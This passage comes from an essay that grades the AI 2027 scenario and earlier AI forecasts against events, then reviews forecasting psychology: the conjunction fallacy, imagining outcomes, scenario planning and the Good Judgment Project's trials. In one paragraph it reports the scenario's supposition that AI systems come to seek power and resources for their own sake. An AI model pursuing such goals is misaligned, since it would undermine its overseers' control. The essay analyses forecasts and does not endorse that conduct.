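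*AI 2027* describes 2027 as the most likely year in its authors' overall forecasts, so this problem may not affect its main date. It could still affect the intervals between events in the story. The problem did not make Kokotajlo's 2021 post too early on chip controls or AI progress at the game Diplomacy, both of which came sooner than he expected.

### Which kinds of claim held up

The table sorts 19 claims from the three scenarios by subject, with each scenario's year in brackets. Graders or the authors singled out most of these claims, so the counts are only a rough guide.

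| Subject | Held up or on track | Happened, but early or late | Wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Models write notes to themselves (2021); assistants are widespread by 2026 (2021); AI outperforms graduates at knowledge work (2024); agents in 2025 are impressive but unreliable (2025) | AI beats people at Diplomacy (2021, early); 85% on SWE-bench Verified (2025, late); AI finds software flaws on a large scale (2025, early) | |
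| Company finances | Revenue pays for $100 million training runs (2021); investment accelerates enormously (2024); OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion (2025) | $500 billion valuation (2025, late) | US shares rise 30% in 2026 (2025) |
| Competition | Chinese models are about six months behind (2025) | | Open models fade (2024); the leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead (2025) |
| Government action | | US chip controls (2021, early) | China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 (2025) |
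| Public reaction | | | AI propaganda surges (2021); AI becomes a much bigger public concern (2025) |

None of the seven capability claims has failed outright, though three had the wrong date. Only one of the seven claims about competition, governments and the public was correct, and another came true early.

The financial forecasts in *AI 2027* were nearly as accurate as the technical ones, even though company finances depend as much on customers and investors as on technology. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. For the end of 2026, the scenario gives the leading company revenue of $55 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July 2026, so the larger of the two was already close to or above $55 billion.

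Revenue forecasts probably did well because revenue had been growing at a fast and fairly steady rate, which forecasters could extend. Nardo similarly argues that forecasters of AI capabilities succeeded by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the result sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no comparable trend to extend when predicting whether a government will take over its AI industry.

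*AI 2027* put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February 2026 its authors estimated that the real lead among American companies was zero to two months. A reader replied that it no longer made sense to speak of one leader, since different companies were ahead in different areas. This error is more serious than predicting a benchmark score too early, because the later chapters follow the decisions of a single company. If OpenBrain's rivals were only weeks behind, its choice to slow down or continue would matter much less.

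The scenario was more accurate about China's distance from the frontier. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind. Lifland and colleagues cite a gap of about four months on a combined index of benchmarks, though they think this may understate the gap. But they judge that the chapter on mid-2026 was mostly wrong. In it, the Chinese government recognises AI's importance, merges the country's projects and gives computing power a very high priority. As far as they know, this hasn't happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain is also secure by then against organised criminals and disgruntled employees, but they don't think OpenAI or Anthropic has reached that level.

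A small play-money prediction market, opened about a year in advance, suggests that this pattern was partly predictable. Traders on *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 70% chance that the leading company would earn $45 billion in 2026 but only a 13% chance that China would nationalise its AI research, although *AI 2027* states both in the same confident tone.

*AI 2027* made its biggest error in expecting AI to become a much more prominent public issue. The survey its authors had chosen to measure this showed no progress. AI seemed to them far more prominent than a year before, so they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. A commenter replied that they had this impression because they spent time with people who follow AI, and one of the authors agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more than his impressions.

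Another suggestion was to leave public concern out of the grade, since public worry does not make AI improve faster. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict when a technical milestone will arrive. But *AI 2027* also describes a society, and public concern is one of the few items that test that description.

The same problem applies to the pace multiplier in general. It measures only how fast events are moving along the scenario's path, on the assumption that they are following it. This works for revenue and test scores, which nearly everyone expected to rise. It is poorly suited to events that departed from the path, such as rivals staying close together or China doing something else.

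### Early accuracy and the untested chapters

Many of the early predictions in *AI 2027* were easy to make. The chapter on mid-2025 came out in April of that year, when OpenAI already sold an agent that could use a web browser. *AI 2027* predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, and in July OpenAI advertised one that could book a trip. It also predicted that users would give agents instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The forecasters later found no especially large amount of this, but they judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct because people were using agents more independently. That may be fair, but a grader could say the same of most forecasts that get the general direction right.

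*AI 2027* deserves credit for making numerical predictions, and its authors for publishing the results and pointing out several of their own failures. It also predicted the speed of AI progress more accurately than most other forecasters, who underestimated it. Someone who relied on *AI 2027* in April 2025 would have expected many things somewhat too early, but would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who relied on the typical superforecaster.

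The events of 2025 are much weaker evidence for the later chapters of *AI 2027*. The scenario predicts better agents, rising revenue and larger data centres for that year, but someone who expected AI to become an important and otherwise normal technology would have predicted them too. World3 was hard to test for the same reason, since its growth phase looked almost the same whether or not a collapse followed. Evidence that AI is greatly accelerating AI research is more informative because fewer people expected it. But, as Tadepalli argues, it does not show that an AI able to do AI research will soon outperform experts in every other field.

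In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's findings very seriously but still thought there was less than a 50% chance that an AI that could take over AI research would arrive in 2027. He worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. The authors had warned in February that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident whether the rapid takeoff would begin in 2027.

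The details after the takeoff are even less certain. One of the most important is that the AI systems come to want things like power and resources for their own sake, because those are useful for almost any goal. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP that he and his co-authors had given this outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and that any single claim about an AI's exact goals would be unlikely. This prediction would therefore probably be wrong even if everything earlier in the scenario happened on schedule.

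The later chapters also rely more on the kinds of events that scenarios have predicted worst. The story of 2025 is mainly about products, test scores and data centres. By the end, governments must decide whether to stop the AI companies, and the United States and China must decide whether to trust each other. Nardo expects politics and culture to shape the future of AI more than technical progress does, and thinks that forecasters who earned their reputations on technical questions have a much weaker record on political and cultural ones.

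## Experiments on vivid detail and on forecasting habits

Readers can't yet compare the later chapters of a scenario like *AI 2027* with events, so they have to judge them by how likely the story sounds. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1970s and found that extra detail can make a story seem more likely, although it can only make the story less likely to come true in full. They have also tested ways to make forecasts more accurate. Some of these worked, but the questions used in the tests closed within months.

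### The invasion of Poland

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would completely suspend relations.

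Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which suit answers that range from under 0.01% to over 50%. The two averages are inconsistent because every future with both events includes a suspension. Psychologists call the mistake of rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy.

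We can't tell from this design which group was further off. Reading about the invasion may have reminded people of a real route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. A good scenario may likewise help readers take a broad outcome more seriously, but it gives them no reason to think the full story is more likely than the outcome alone.

The effect was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which participants rated 0.22% likely on its own and 0.36% likely when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. If so, the most persuasive detail is a plausible cause that readers would not have thought of themselves.

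People are more likely to judge two things together more probable than one of them alone when the two seem linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made this mistake. Detailed forecasts contain many such links, since each development is supposed to help cause the next.

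### Is it only the wording?

The best-known conjunction problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and an active feminist than just a bank teller. Critics have suggested many explanations that don't involve a reasoning error, and *From is to ought, and back* lists several. For example, people might take "bank teller" to mean one who is *not* a feminist, or read "and" as "or".

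Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule these out. When they described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of students still rated the combination higher. When they asked students which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the combination. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the mistake. Most doctors made it too when ranking a patient's possible symptoms, and 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had understood the question correctly.

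As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, each group asked the Poland question saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The objection that people read the shorter statement as excluding the longer one therefore doesn't apply here. Showing each group one statement is also closer to how people read scenarios, since they usually see the full story without the bare outcome next to it.

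The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the Linda effect came from the ambiguous word "and", and that it would disappear if people estimated how many women out of a group fitted each description. He and Kahneman agreed on a set of tests, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) found that asking for numbers of people did not remove the effect by itself, but that the effect disappeared when they used Hertwig's clearer phrases and also took the irrelevant items off the list. Chandrashekar and colleagues later repeated part of this work with 1,032 people and found the effect again for Linda, with no sign that ambiguity explained it, but not for another character, James.

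In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin report that far fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy when a correct answer earned a small reward, and fewer still when they could consult one or two others. The evidence is also limited in range. In *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact*, Veloz and Sobetska (2024) reviewed a sample of experiments from 1983 to 2016 and found that most covered only a narrow part of the possible cases.

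The effect is real, but its size varies widely with the problem and the setting. The Poland result, which is the most relevant to scenarios, comes from a single sample of forecasters judging an event they thought very unlikely, so we can't use it to estimate how much a reader overrates a long story about AI.

### Imagining an outcome

People also tend to think an event more likely after they imagine it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes an experiment in which 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. In a similar experiment on college football, students who imagined a good season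 thought the team more likely to be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict better results for the team.

How likely people think an event is seems to depend partly on how easily they can imagine it. Sherman, Reynolds and colleagues had students imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about concrete, familiar symptoms then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague symptoms that were hard to picture thought they were *less* likely to. A scenario with named companies and monthly dates may therefore seem more credible than an abstract forecast with equally good support.

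Writing a scenario may also raise the writer's own confidence in it. Koehler's review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) argues that people who explain or imagine a possibility temporarily assume that it is true, which changes how they weigh evidence and search for more. Any task that requires this assumption should make them more confident in that possibility and less confident in the alternatives. Kokotajlo made this assumption at every step of "What 2026 Looks Like". That is a sensible way to keep a story consistent, but by Koehler's account it should also make the author too confident in it.

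### Several scenarios instead of one

Imagining several contrasting futures, as scenario planners do, may reduce overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker tested this in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Business students forecast quantities such as profit margins for strategic issues they had chosen, and they gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) got the opposite result. Their psychology students forecast quantities such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over five decades, and those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the topics they forecast. The two experiments also measured different things, and a student can give a wider range while feeling surer of the single number in the middle of it.

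In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops where transport planners, executives and other experts judged real investments over a 30-year horizon. At a workshop for an American port, the experts changed 69% of their judgements after considering several scenarios, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. At another workshop, the share of choices that went to the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50%, which is useful if the future is uncertain. These workshops had no control group either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

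Before seeing the full set, each expert at the port worked with one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random within each type of organisation. When experts changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if it suited their scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if their scenario made it wasteful. Part of this could be a wish to be consistent, because the experts in each group had voted on which investments suited their scenario. Still, it suggests that people who plan for AI after reading only one scenario may be swayed by it.

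Common instructions for writing contrasting scenarios may not produce much contrast. Planners often ask for outcomes that are extreme but "plausible", hoping to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people to choose extreme values for either the course of the coronavirus pandemic or the British housing market. Requests for "surprising" values produced more extreme answers than requests for "probable" ones, but requests for "plausible" values did not. Asking for surprising outcomes can therefore widen the range of scenarios, though a wider range isn't necessarily more accurate.

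### The Good Judgment Project's trials

The best experiments on accuracy come from the Good Judgment Project. It was one of five university teams that competed to forecast world events in a series of tournaments held from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The team ran experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which had 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

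The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of training or none. The training in probability taught them to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened), to average estimates from models, polls and experts, to extend trends, and to watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

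The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project added up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice as high as the ones used so far, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.50.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
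| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training reduced the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork reduced the error of untrained people by 17% to 38%. These gains look smaller when expressed as probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave about 56% to the outcome that occurred would have an error score of 0.39. Scores of 0.36, 0.28 and 0.19 would correspond to about 58%, 63% and 69%.

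*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that training of under an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Chang and colleagues could not tell which parts of the training worked, so the trials are evidence for the training as a whole, not for using base rates or trends in particular.

In the first year, some volunteers instead learned to think in scenarios. They practised imagining new futures and drawing decision trees, and learned not to predict too much change. This training also made them more accurate, but by less than the probability training did. Among people working alone, the scores for the middle two weeks were 0.40 with no training, 0.40 with scenario training and 0.36 with probability training.

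Team members received extra instruction in how to explain their forecasts and criticise each other's, so the benefit attributed to teamwork may have come from the discussion, the instruction or both.

The researchers chose the superforecasters for their accuracy, not at random, and did not leave a similar group of top performers working alone. The table therefore can't separate the benefit of elite teams from the ability their members already had. Luck alone doesn't explain their earlier accuracy. Lucky forecasters should fall back towards the average the following year, but Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the superforecasters did not in either of two years.

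All of these results concern short-term questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average and never for more than 418. The project did not test longer-range forecasts, such as those of the economy in 2035.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging forecasts has a mathematical advantage that doesn't depend on how far ahead they look. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, which measure squared error, are 0.64 and 0.04, for an average of 0.34. Their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. The Brier score of an average forecast can never be worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can easily be worse than the best forecaster's score.

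The project's most accurate method also gave more weight to some forecasters than others, gave less weight to older forecasts, and then moved the combined forecast away from 50%. The last step makes sense if forecasters know different things. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two people each have an independent clue that justifies 70%. Someone with both clues should be 84% confident, but averaging the two forecasts gives only 70%.

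If two people both forecast 70% because they have the same clue, 70% is already correct, and moving their average further from 50% would be a mistake. AI forecasters mostly read the same benchmark results and few essays, so this adjustment is riskier for them. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, both superforecasters and experts expected too little progress in AI, so combining their forecasts would not have corrected the error.

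### Frequent, small updates

Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for people in ordinary teams. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's forecasters and found that those who updated more often were more accurate. Forecasters with more political knowledge and more open minds were also more accurate, which fits Tetlock's earlier finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs. Pavel Atanasov and other project members later found that the best forecasters made frequent, small updates. The worst tended to keep their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

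This is a correlation, since the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to update more often. People who keep returning to a question are probably also more interested in it and better informed. The scoring also rewarded updating, because it averaged each forecast over all the days a question was open, and most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Forecasts of 100% were right about 70% of the time when made early in the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time when made near the end.

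Even forecasters who update well can score badly on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether there would be a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone.

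A published scenario also benefits less from updating than a tournament forecast does. Lifland and Kokotajlo have revised their AI timelines several times, which helps people who read the latest version but can't improve the forecast that others relied on a year earlier.

### Which habits have support?

The table combines these experiments with the historical records. Some habits have good support for forecasts months ahead, and others have weaker support for forecasts decades ahead, but no experiment shows that any of them improves forecasts more than ten years ahead.

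| Habit | Evidence that it improves accuracy | Tested beyond ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| Following measured trends | Correlation in Mullins's graded forecasts, and hindcasts of technology costs. In experiments, only as part of a training package | Yes, in both the graded forecasts and the hindcasts |
| Knowing the field | Correlation in the long-range forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored | Yes. Specialists had an advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders |
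| Giving probabilities | Nothing yet from these trials, because everyone gave them. They do make forecasts easier to score | Tetlock scored some after 25 years, but had no comparison group without them |
| Starting from base rates | Experiment, but only as part of a training package | No |
| Combining judgements | Experiment for teamwork, and a mathematical argument for averaging | Not by experiment, though the mathematics applies at any horizon |
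| Revising often | Correlation. It should also limit assumption drag, the continued use of outdated assumptions | No |
| Keeping chains short | Nothing yet. Probability theory shows that long chains are less likely to hold in full, but no experiment has compared the accuracy of forecasters who use short and long ones | No |
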